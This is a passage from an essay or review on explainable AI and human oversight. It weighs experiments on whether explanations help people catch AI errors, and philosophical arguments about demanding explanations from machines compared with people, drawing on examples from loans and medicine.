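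This experiment measured the AI's influence and could not count caught errors, because there is no agreed right dose for such patients. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* did include deliberately wrong advice. Clinicians read descriptions of patients together with a recommended antidepressant, which was either the experts' top choice or their lowest-ranked one. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations did not protect the clinicians from the bad recommendations. Jabbour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with clinicians who saw diagnoses from biased models.

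Heat maps have not helped much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in performance between people who saw explanations and people who saw only the AI's output.

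*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, so they had no AI errors to catch. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with an AI's help. Explanations shown with confidence scores made them more likely to reject wrong advice, but also more likely to reject right advice. They seem to have become more sceptical in general, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. This could still be an improvement where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as in detecting tumours.

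Evidence about a system's performance may be more useful to an overseer than an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews. People who learned the model's accuracy were better than people who saw heat maps at telling whether to follow the AI or their own judgement.

### When an explanation makes the answer cheap to check

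The best-known positive result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with a total of 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted route to the exit the AI had picked. If the exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

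In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how much effort the route saves. It saves almost none in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but in a large one, following the route and checking it for walls is much easier than finding the way oneself.

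The other studies support this account. When the explanation gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits as often as they did with no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

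Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why earlier experiments found so little benefit from explanations. In one of them, people estimated the calories in a photo of a meal, and the explanation listed the AI's estimate for each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much work as making the estimate. Buijsman cites a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues that supports this view. In it, explanations designed to make the AI's answers easier to check reduced overreliance and improved performance.

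However, ease of checking can't be all that matters. In the maze task, a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall also proves that the exit is right, and the study paired every wrong exit with a visibly broken route. Real explanations come with no such guarantee. A list of factors may take seconds to read but look just as sensible when the output is wrong.

The highlighted route is also an odd explanation, because the simulated AI had not followed any route and the line would have been equally useful coming from a different program. People can use it to check whether the answer is right, which makes it a justification in the sense used earlier. The maze studies are therefore good evidence for giving overseers something they can check, but weaker evidence for giving them the system's actual reasons.

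An explanation of a loan rejection can help a loan officer catch a mistake if it points to a fact the officer can check. For example, if the explanation cites a car loan, the officer can check whether the applicant has already paid it off. A chart of how much each of 20 features contributed to the rejection takes a lot of reading and doesn't point the officer to any particular fact to check.

### Language models and agents

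Language models can explain any answer in fluent prose, which can make their mistakes harder to catch. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research showing that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. This fits the maze results, since people can check a source and can spot a contradiction without special knowledge.

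In an experiment by Spatola (2024), which Buijsman describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot, and those who got explanations with the answers relied on it less than those who got only answers. When the chatbot began to make more mistakes, their reliance did not fall, and those who had relied on it most did worst. It's hard to say why explanations lowered reliance here and raised it elsewhere. Perhaps it's because people can test the steps of a puzzle's solution for themselves, which they often can't do with a factual claim.

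*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested plain-language explanations of advice from an AI that combined several types of data. The explanations increased "appropriate reliance", which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Splitting the advice by data type also raised appropriate reliance, even though people then overrode measurably less of the wrong advice. If most advice is right, a measure like this can improve while more errors get through.

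In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence behind its answers more tended to report relying on it less. These are only correlations, and the first was weak (r = 0.26). Sceptical people may simply be more inclined to look at evidence.

Persuasive text can mislead experts too. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 knowledge workers in which AI help improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similarly difficult. Mollick, one of the researchers, says that on a problem with misleading data, consultants were right 84% of the time without AI and 60–70% of the time with it.

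Overseeing an AI agent involves more than checking a single answer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Running tests takes little effort, but Dhanorkar and colleagues cite studies of code changes that passed their tests and still didn't work. Because the study relied on developers' own accounts of their work, it can't show how many errors they miss.

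### An argument for people who care only about outcomes

Someone who cares only about outcomes might conclude that a bank or hospital should simply use the most accurate system available. Buijsman argues that this overlooks the person who stands between the system and the decision. In steps, his argument is:

1. If only outcomes matter, what counts is how often the final decisions are right.
2. In high-risk uses, a person usually makes the final decision.
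3. People follow many wrong outputs and overrule many right ones, so a more accurate system may not lead to more accurate decisions.
4. Good explanations would help people follow and overrule systems appropriately.
5. Therefore even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want explanations.

The experiments support step 3. Buijsman misinterprets the one with hotel reviews but is right about Dell'Acqua's, in which raising the AI assistant's accuracy from 75% to 85% had no measurable effect on the recruiters' accuracy.

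Step 4 is much weaker, because the explanations that researchers have tested rarely helped. Buijsman acknowledges this, but replies that participants in these studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs, which they should have been if they had come to understand it. So the explanations failed to produce understanding, and the experiments provide little evidence about what understanding would achieve. He adds that people explain themselves to one another when a lot is at stake, and probably wouldn't go to the trouble if it didn't improve their decisions.

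This is a fair reply, but it turns step 4 into a prediction about explanations that mostly don't exist yet. That prediction could never be proved wrong if every explanation that failed to help were counted as not a real one. Testing whether people can predict the AI's outputs avoids this problem, because it measures their understanding separately from the quality of their decisions. Explanations did help people predict outputs in the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, so researchers could check whether people helped in this way also catch more errors.

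Explanations might not help people catch more mistakes. Understanding a system makes its behaviour less surprising, but to recognise an error, people also need to know something about the right answer. For example, a loan officer might understand a model well enough to predict every rejection, and know that it rejects any applicant who has been in their job for less than a year. The officer still couldn't tell which of these applicants would have repaid.

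Step 3 supports other conclusions besides Buijsman's. If people use accurate systems badly, one could make outputs easier to check, give the system a different role in the decision (which Buijsman himself ends up proposing) or stop asking people to make the final decision.

### Does oversight weaken as AI improves?

If the model makes fewer mistakes, the officer has less reason to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call a version of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep people checking an AI rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. An organisation may then prefer to do without oversight, or even to use a less reliable AI, although careful oversight of the more reliable one would give the best results.

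Suppose, for example, that a bank pays the officer a bonus for each correct decision. Checking an application takes effort the officer values at €2 and reveals half of the model's errors. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the officer's chance of a bonus by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the officer only if the bonus is at least €2 / 0.05 = €40. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least €400, and the bank pays it on nearly every application. If an error costs the bank €1,000, a check still saves it €5 on average and takes only €2 of effort, but no bank would pay €400 per correct decision to get the officer to check.

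The result depends on how the bank pays the officer. It could instead offer €400 for each error the officer catches, which would cost it about €2 per application. But then it would need to check the overrulings and penalise the wrong ones, or the officer would do best to overrule everything. It could also plant known errors among the outputs, so that the officer sees mistakes more often. Or it could make checking easier. An explanation that cut the effort from €2 to 20 cents would reduce the original bonus from €400 to €40.

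The paradox is a serious problem in practice only if overseers respond mainly to pay and their employers can't reward attention more directly. The maze study with bonuses supports the first condition, at least for online workers. Many doctors and loan officers presumably have reasons besides pay to be careful.

Decisions may improve even if officers become less vigilant. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and an officer catches half of its errors, errors get through in 5% of cases. If the model's error rate drops to 1% and the officer stops checking, errors get through in only 1% of cases. Decisions get worse only if the share of errors the officer misses grows by a larger factor than the model's error rate falls.

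Dell'Acqua has a mathematical model in which this happens. In a simplified version, checking always reveals the right answer, but the officer thinks it worth the effort only if the AI's chance of being right is below 90%. The officer therefore checks everything and makes no mistakes when the AI is right 89% of the time, but checks nothing and gets 9% of decisions wrong when it is right 91% of the time. If checks are less effective, the drop in accuracy is smaller, and further improvements in the AI soon make up for it.

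Overseers may also lose skills they don't use. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that they keep their competence through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually becomes less able to notice what a contract has left out. The lawyer would also be worse at judging an explanation, because that takes the same knowledge.

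The argument that overseers lose skill through disuse is plausible, but the article doesn't measure lost skill. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots failed to catch errors about 55% of the time even though the information they needed was in front of them. This is evidence of automation bias, which can affect pilots whose skills are intact. To establish the argument, researchers would have to test overseers without the AI before and after a long period of relying on it, and show that their skills decline and that the decline makes them miss more errors. They would also have to show that regular practice without the AI, which the article recommends, doesn't prevent the decline.

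More skill doesn't always improve oversight, either. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters gained more than inexperienced ones from the 75% accurate system, but less from the 85% accurate system and the nearly perfect one. He suggests that the experienced recruiters tended to think for themselves more, which helps only when the AI is wrong often enough.

### Committing in advance to defer

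Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues more radically that people's poor record as overseers is a reason to defer to the AI. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they trust their own judgement and depart from the AI's advice in exactly the cases where following it would help most. He thinks decision-makers who recognise this limitation should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he couldn't resist the Sirens' song. If they don't, other people may make the commitment for them.

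Such a commitment would have helped Dell'Acqua's recruiters a lot with the 85% system, but would have made almost no difference with the 75% one. The consultants with the misleading data did better without AI, so Himmelreich needs evidence, before anyone commits, that the system is better than the people at the type of case in question. He also needs to show that people in that line of work mistake hard cases for easy ones, and that neither training nor a warning about difficult cases would fix this.

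It also matters where the AI makes its mistakes. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) points out that an AI may outperform people at tasks they find hard, yet fail at something as simple as counting the r's in "strawberry". The paper hypothesizes that people rely too much on how hard a task is for humans when they judge whether an AI can do it. If so, they may abandon a good system after one silly error, which supports Himmelreich. But silly errors are also the ones people catch best. A loan officer who has promised always to defer to the AI would have to approve a rejection even after spotting an obvious mistake in the income figure.

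The commitment could allow exceptions, but they would have to be specific, such as when an income figure contradicts the payslip. An exception for "obvious mistakes" would recreate the problem, because it would depend on the officer's sense of what is obvious, which Himmelreich distrusts.

Evidence about accuracy isn't enough to support his claim that others may impose the commitment. If the bank forbids the officer to overrule the model, it can't reasonably hold the officer responsible for wrongful rejections. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires the ability to override outputs. Someone would still have to decide when the commitment should end, for instance because the model has become less accurate since the bank last tested it.

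## Does a demand for explanation ask for too much?

People who think a demand for explanation is excessive may mean that nobody can meet it, that meeting it would make decisions less accurate, or that it holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. None of these complaints implies the others. A bank might be able to explain its loan model fully without making it less accurate, and still object that nobody demands as much of its loan officers.

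### If nobody can meet the demand

According to the principle that "ought implies can", people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If nobody can explain why a bank's opaque model rejected an application, then under this principle the bank seems to have no duty to explain the rejection.

The demand for explanation is usually conditional. If a bank uses a model to decide about loans, it must be able to explain the decisions. A bank that can't explain them can always comply by not using the model. Similarly, someone whose eyesight is too poor to pass a driving test is not exempt from the test. A committee of the British House of Lords reasoned this way in a 2018 report, quoted in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018). The committee held that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on people's lives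 unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It added that this may mean delaying the use of neural networks.

The principle has more force after a decision has been made. Once the bank has used an opaque model to reject someone, it can't give the model's reasons, so it has no duty to give them. But it may still be to blame for choosing such a model, and it can decide the application again in a way it can explain.

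Sometimes not using the system would be terrible. Suppose an opaque test is the only way to detect a deadly infection in time. The hospital could comply with the demand for explanation by not using the test, but patients would die. Those deaths would be a good reason to relax the demand, even though the hospital could meet it. So if the demand applies only when a system is used, the objection that nobody can meet it becomes an objection that meeting it would do too much harm.

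Whether the demand is too much also depends on how much the explanation has to include. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of essential opacity, by which a process is essentially opaque to someone who, by their nature, cannot know all of its relevant elements. A large network is probably opaque to everyone in this sense, which would rule out a complete explanation but not a true, partial one. The House of Lords committee asked for an explanation that is both full and satisfactory, but a satisfactory explanation may be possible even when a full one is not.

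### What explanation costs in accuracy

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) says it is a myth that more accurate models must be harder to explain, though many developers believe it. Rudin's view is most plausible for structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or years in a job. Rudin holds that complex models often have no significant advantage over much simpler ones for such data, and recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

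In one sense there is always a trade-off, because readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best model overall is at least as accurate as the best readable one. Within a formal framework, Agarwal proves the stronger claim that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. But neither point shows that the difference is large, and developers don't always find the best model. With little data, a complex model may learn accidental features of its training examples and do worse on new cases. So Rudin and Agarwal can both be right, and the size of the accuracy gap has to be measured.

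Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), measured it for two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of about 1,000 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Bell and colleagues trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of interpretable model. Because the school and the assessors could deal with only 25% of cases, they also measured how often the models were right about the cases they ranked in the top quarter. The best results were:

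| | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| **Students, all predictions** | 89% | 88% |
| **Students, top quarter** | 77% | 77% |
| **Houses, all predictions** | 89% | 88% |
| **Houses, top quarter** | 85% | 78% |

Over all predictions, the difference was less than one percentage point before rounding. But the black box was clearly better for the assessors. If they used it to choose 2,500 out of 10,000 houses to inspect, about 175 more of those houses would be above the price threshold. The same models on the same data can therefore show a negligible trade-off by one measure and a substantial one by another.

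INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) supports the same conclusion with a larger comparison. It reports tests on nearly 100 datasets, in which a more explainable model could replace a black box without loss of accuracy about 70% of the time. In the remaining 30% or so, choosing the more explainable model reduced accuracy.

The gap in accuracy is usually larger for images, sound and free text. A single pixel means little by itself, so a model has to combine thousands of them into useful features, and people find those combinations hard to read. With loan data, people have already done much of this work by choosing the table's columns. The complaint about accuracy is therefore weak for the loan model and much stronger for a system that looks for tumours in brain scans.

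Choosing an interpretable model doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Bell and colleagues asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate to predict a model's output and pick its most important feature. Overall, participants did about equally well with black boxes and interpretable models, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. They often assumed that the feature at the top of a decision tree was the most important one, even when it wasn't.

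The survey does not show that the assessors could have the more accurate black box without losing any explainability. The black box in the survey was a random forest, which was right about 78% of its top quarter of houses, no better than the decision tree. The 85% figure came from a different model, which the participants never saw. The participants also saw a list of the most important features for every model, and made only one prediction per model. Predicting an output from such a list is useful, but it is much less than knowing why the model rejected a particular applicant.

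Even if an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box, the final decisions may be as accurate, because people can correct the model's errors. Suppose that on 10,000 loan applications a black box makes 1,100 errors and a scorecard makes 1,200. If nobody corrects the black box, the scorecard leads to better decisions once officers and applicants correct more than 100 of its errors, or about one in twelve, without adding new ones. This seems achievable if many errors come from outdated facts that an applicant can point out, though the experiments with explanations give little reason to expect it from officers alone. With scans, the gap may be too large for doctors to close. If a black box finds 90 out of 100 tumours and an interpretable model finds 70, doctors would have to find 20 of the 30 tumours that the interpretable model missed to match the black box.

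### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and Maclaurin, two philosophers, wrote their paper with Knott, a computer scientist, and Gavaghan, a lawyer. It is the best-known statement of the complaint that people demand more of machines than of one another. In steps, the argument is:

1. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and may make up their reasons afterwards.
2. We nevertheless accept their stated reasons as sufficient, even from judges.
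3. How transparent a decision has to be should depend on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
4. Therefore the kind of explanation that we accept from people should also be sufficient for machines.

Zerilli and colleagues describe this kind of explanation using Daniel Dennett's distinction between three "stances". The physical stance explains behaviour by the laws of physics and chemistry, the design stance by how a thing's parts work together, and the intentional stance by beliefs, aims and reasons. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, and we would not expect her to describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that a bank should likewise tell applicants which factors counted and how heavily, but need not describe the "innards" of its model.

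They support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and dispute only what form the explanation should take. They recommend styles of explanation that another research group had tested with examples from car insurance. These include feature attributions and counterfactuals, such as telling a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest tier if 10% or less of their driving had been at night. Some of the methods behind such explanations can mislead, as the loan applicant's "income: 0" showed, so this standard is harder to meet than it looks.

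The classic evidence for step 1 is a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study it describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a later experiment by Johansson and colleagues, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most participants didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

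Zerilli and colleagues cite a review of research on trials, which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, although most try hard to be impartial. They also quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one of getting a loan from a human credit checker. A credit checker influenced by appearance would presumably record a different reason for refusing a loan, such as insufficient income.

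These findings show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but they don't show how often this happens at work. Choosing between faces takes seconds and follows no rules, whereas a loan officer may have to work through a written lending policy. As Peters points out, even if people are often wrong about their reasons, their decisions may sometimes be more transparent than a machine's.

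Step 2 is also too simple. In 2019, Apple's credit card business offered a woman one twentieth of her husband's credit limit. INSEAD reports that when she complained, representatives told her, "I don't know why, but I swear we're not discriminating." A loan officer who said the same about their own decision would not satisfy her either. When people suspect discrimination, they look at how the officer treated similar applicants rather than just accepting the stated reason.

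If our standards really are inconsistent, we could also remove the inconsistency by demanding more of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that longer and more technical explanations are often less useful. This seems right about explanations for applicants, but an auditor may need more detail, regardless of whether the bank uses officers or a model.

Step 3 is the most plausible premise, but it may lead to stricter rules for AI than Zerilli and colleagues expect. They consider the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that high stakes call for high standards in either case. But more is at stake when a model decides a million applications than when an officer decides a thousand, so by their own principle the model should usually have to meet the higher standard.

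### Faults in the design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with an example from aviation. In 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's software adjusted the angle of its nose and relied heavily on a single sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned and sent a wrong reading, the software pushed the nose down.

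From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to lower the nose. Engineers can't work out what to repair from this description. They need to know that the design allowed a single faulty sensor to produce that belief.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes calls for such an explanation. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder, not a wish to insult people. But we don't understand the brain well enough to explain most human decisions this way, and we can't easily rewire it. People choose how to design an algorithm, so they are more responsible for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that algorithms should be held to a higher standard by default, though other considerations, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque system, can override it.

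The example shows that some people, mainly investigators and engineers, need more than an intentional-stance explanation. But Zerilli and colleagues are thinking mostly of the people affected by a decision, such as a rejected applicant, who doesn't need the same explanation as a crash investigator.

Engineers had also specified how the aircraft's software used the sensor, so other engineers could find the fault in the design. If a neural network had learned to rely on one sensor, reading its weights would not have revealed this, but feeding it false readings in a simulator might have. The crash is therefore a good argument for giving investigators access to a system and letting them experiment on it, but a weaker one for requiring an explanation of every output.

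Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns systems that are working properly. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures made of 1,200 pixels. Somewhere inside, it might calculate

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅,

where each x is the colour value of a pixel, and the result might decide whether it reports a dog. No ordinary belief corresponds to this quantity. But for Dennett, an intentional-stance explanation is genuine only if the beliefs it attributes make the system's behaviour reliably predictable. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that no such explanation exists for this network, which they call a "proper" black box, and that we have to explain it at the level of design.

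It is hard to see how a design-level explanation would help, because it is the formula that nobody can interpret. The argument shows that some machines may be unable to meet the human standard, but not that they can meet a higher one. It may also exaggerate how common such machines are, since the recent studies of neurons suggest that many of a network's internal quantities have a meaning people can recognise.

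Attributing a simple belief to a network can also predict its output without matching anything in the formula. If the network is accurate, "it thinks there is a dog" predicts its output well whenever the picture shows one. The prediction fails when the network makes a mistake, which is when an overseer most needs an explanation.

### Unfamiliar mistakes

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if machines are as transparent as people, we should demand more transparency from them, because what remains hidden in them is more dangerous. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips because this is an effective way to follow its instructions. The hidden processes in human brains don't lead people to do that. Hill's everyday example is discrimination. Human racism is at least predictable, whereas an opaque model might discriminate,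 and hide it, in new ways.

Hill attributes the difference to how human brains and AI systems develop. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments and are much alike, while AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly.

Image classifiers already make mistakes unlike those people make. Koskinen describes a 2018 experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, garish patch that anyone can print out. When the patch appears in a photograph, classifiers tend to report a toaster, whatever else the photograph shows. A bank hiring a loan officer already knows a lot about the mistakes the officer might make, because it knows what people are like, but it has no such background knowledge about a new network.

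Hill also calls the hidden processes in people "safe", which is generous given the harm people have done to one another. The point about familiarity doesn't depend on that claim, but it supports a broader demand than one for explanation. If the problem is that nobody knows which mistakes to expect, testing a system under many conditions would also help.

### Living up to one's reasons

Peters accepts that people sometimes make up their reasons, but argues that they then tend to act on them afterwards. Giving a reason commits a person to acting consistently with it, and others will criticise them if they don't. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and cites a lack of experience, though the real cause was something else. If the recruiter then hires someone with equally little experience, colleagues will object. To avoid this, the recruiter may start taking experience into account, so that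 the stated reason becomes a real one.

Peters finds support for this in follow-ups to the experiment with the swapped photographs. When participants later chose between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had given reasons for, even though they had originally rejected it. In a similar experiment with political statements, people who had justified an opinion that wasn't theirs often still held it a week later.

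An explanation tool has no such effect on the model it explains. Peters imagines a model that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and a tool that reports age as the decisive factor when the model actually used ethnicity. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because nothing in the system makes the model conform to it. Peters argues that if developers forced the model to follow its simplified explanations, they would lose the accuracy that led them to choose a black box.

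This is a real difference, but it helps the next applicant more than the current one. If an officer rejects Ben because of his accent but cites his debts, Ben has suffered discrimination even if the officer judges everyone by their debts from then on. The follow-up experiments also show that people stick to a choice, not that they apply a stated reason to new cases. Peters argues that people must be fairly consistent, since others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. But an applicant usually sees only one decision, so such accusations might be rare even if officers were very inconsistent.

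Human decisions may be explicable in another way. Peters notes that experts' intuitions often began as explicit rules. A doctor who can no longer say why a patient looks ill may have learned the signs deliberately, from teachers who gave reasons for them. Adams, who defends explicability as a principle of medical ethics, builds on this to answer the double-standard argument. Even when clinicians can't explain their decisions, other people often can, by looking at the clinicians' training and the norms of their profession. Adams asks why an explanation we find for ourselves should be worse than one the doctor gives us.

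Social explanations of this kind account better for what doctors have in common than for a single decision. Two doctors who went to the same medical school may disagree about a patient, and their shared training won't explain why. A model also has a history that people can investigate. Adams's own example is a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. It learned this because the hospitals that supplied the data had treated patients with asthma especially aggressively. So machines differ from doctors in degree in this respect, and the difference is greatest when nobody knows where a model's data came from.

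### Trust in science

Philosophers who write about science also disagree about the comparison with people. Scientists constantly depend on results that they can't check themselves. Koskinen, like many philosophers of science, thinks this is acceptable only if scientists can trust one another. Trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed, so scientists can trust only someone who can answer for what they do. A biologist who doesn't understand how a microscope works can trust the engineers who built it. If a network is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to answer for it as the engineers can for the microscope.

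Koskinen objects that Durán's computational reliabilism shows only why scientists may rely on a system, not whom they can trust. This matters most when the work involves value judgements. Suppose sociologists use a network to sort a million social media posts into hateful and harmless ones. Someone has to take responsibility for which posts count as hateful, but in Koskinen's view no one can do so in an informed way.

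Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers that this standard would also rule out trust in human scientists. If it required a full account of the processes behind their classifications, no scientist could meet it, because human minds are opaque too. If scientists can meet it with less than a full account, then perhaps an opaque system can too.

Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques in the scan, describe her training on thousands of other scans and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. When a neural network makes the diagnosis, an explanation tool can highlight parts of the scan, and developers can report how they trained the network and how accurate it is. They can hide the highlighted parts to test whether the network depends on them. Peters thinks that, in addition to showing that the system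 is accurate, developers must work with scientists on the design, monitor the system, and make its explanations understandable and sufficiently faithful.

Koskinen, as quoted by Peters, answers that the two cases are not equivalent, because scientists can publicly provide everything others need to evaluate a result and explanation tools cannot. Peters's 2022 paper suggests one way to support this. A radiologist who cites plaques commits herself to looking for plaques in the next scan, but a heat map creates no such commitment for the network. The two papers don't contradict each other, since the later one claims only that human scientists are not fully transparent. That claim is enough to defeat a demand for full transparency, but it doesn't show that human and AI explanations are equally good.

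*Of Opaque Oracles*, another reply to Koskinen, argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without the kind of trust that Koskinen requires. Its example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The case is favourable because laboratories can determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction. The example is a good answer to Koskinen's general claim about opaque systems, but it does less to settle who is accountable for value judgements, such as where hateful speech begins, which no experiment can determine.

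### If the system is well tested and rarely changes

Suppose the bank has used the same loan model for ten years, tested it on many kinds of applicant and compared its scores with what borrowers repaid. Hill's objection is then much weaker. Hill concedes that there might be no relevant difference between people and an opaque AI if it changed as slowly and was as predictable as we are, and we had observed it for a long time. The loan model comes fairly close to this, at least for the kinds of applicant the bank has seen, but a language model that its developer replaces every few months does not.

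Adams's contrast also weakens, because after ten years there are plenty of records to explain the model's usual behavior. The model is also more consistent than an officer who tries to live up to stated reasons, because it is a fixed calculation that gives the same application the same score every time.

Peters's objection to explanation tools still applies. If the tool gives age as the reason when the model uses ethnicity, ten years of accurate predictions will not make that explanation true. The bank could rely on the model's record and still give applicants false reasons.

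Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument from design faults still applies to the rare failures that testing did not reveal, because engineers can't work out from the model's good record what to fix when one happens. Their argument about proper black boxes also still holds, since testing a network doesn't give its internal quantities a meaning. But if the bank has good evidence of how the model behaves, the lack of an intentional-stance explanation is a weaker reason not to use the model.

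Koskinen's worry remains wherever an output depends on a value judgement. Ten years of repayments might show that applicants with gaps in their employment default more often, but not whether it is acceptable to count parental leave against them. Someone at the bank has to answer for that decision, and can do so only after finding out that the model penalises parental leave, for example by removing the gap from a parent's application and running it again.

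## What can validation establish without an explanation?

A bank that has compared ten years of its loan model's scores with repayments knows how often outputs of a given kind are right, even if nobody can explain a single rejection. Conversely, a bank can be able to explain why the model gave an applicant a score of 0.38 without knowing how often outputs of that kind are right.

A new bank's managers might write a six-factor scorecard and pick the weights by instinct. A loan officer could then tell an applicant exactly why their score was low, for example because a debt-to-income ratio of 45% lowered it by 30 points. But the bank has never lent to anyone, so nobody would know how many applicants with that score will repay.

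By contrast, the bank with the opaque network has lent to a random sample of applicants whom it would normally reject. Of 1,000 with scores around 0.38, 380 repaid, so the score is a good estimate of the chance of repayment. The bank still can't tell whether a particular applicant scored 0.38 because of their debts or their postcode.

An explanation can still help with validation, because someone has to decide which outputs count as similar. Out of 100 applicants with a score of 0.38, perhaps 10 have an employment gap from parental leave, and 7 of those 10 would repay, compared with 31 of the other 90. The score is right for the group as a whole but much too low for those who took parental leave. If an explanation reveals that employment gaps lower the score, the bank has a reason to check these applicants separately, though only repayment records can show that 70% of them repay.

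### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

Much of the case for relying on validation comes from the history of medicine. In a 2019 argument that Buijsman sets out, Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for about fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

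Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked just as well. In another trial, researchers hoped to protect people at high risk of lung cancer by giving them beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying more often than the control group.

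London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) describes the reasoning as a consistency argument that hospitals should judge AI by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

Buijsman objects that a treatment is not a decision. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say they prescribed it because it has helped similar patients. An AI system takes part in the decision itself, where people expect reasons. But the doctor's reason is a validation result. A doctor who follows a well-tested diagnostic system can give the same kind of reason, that the system has usually been right about similar patients.

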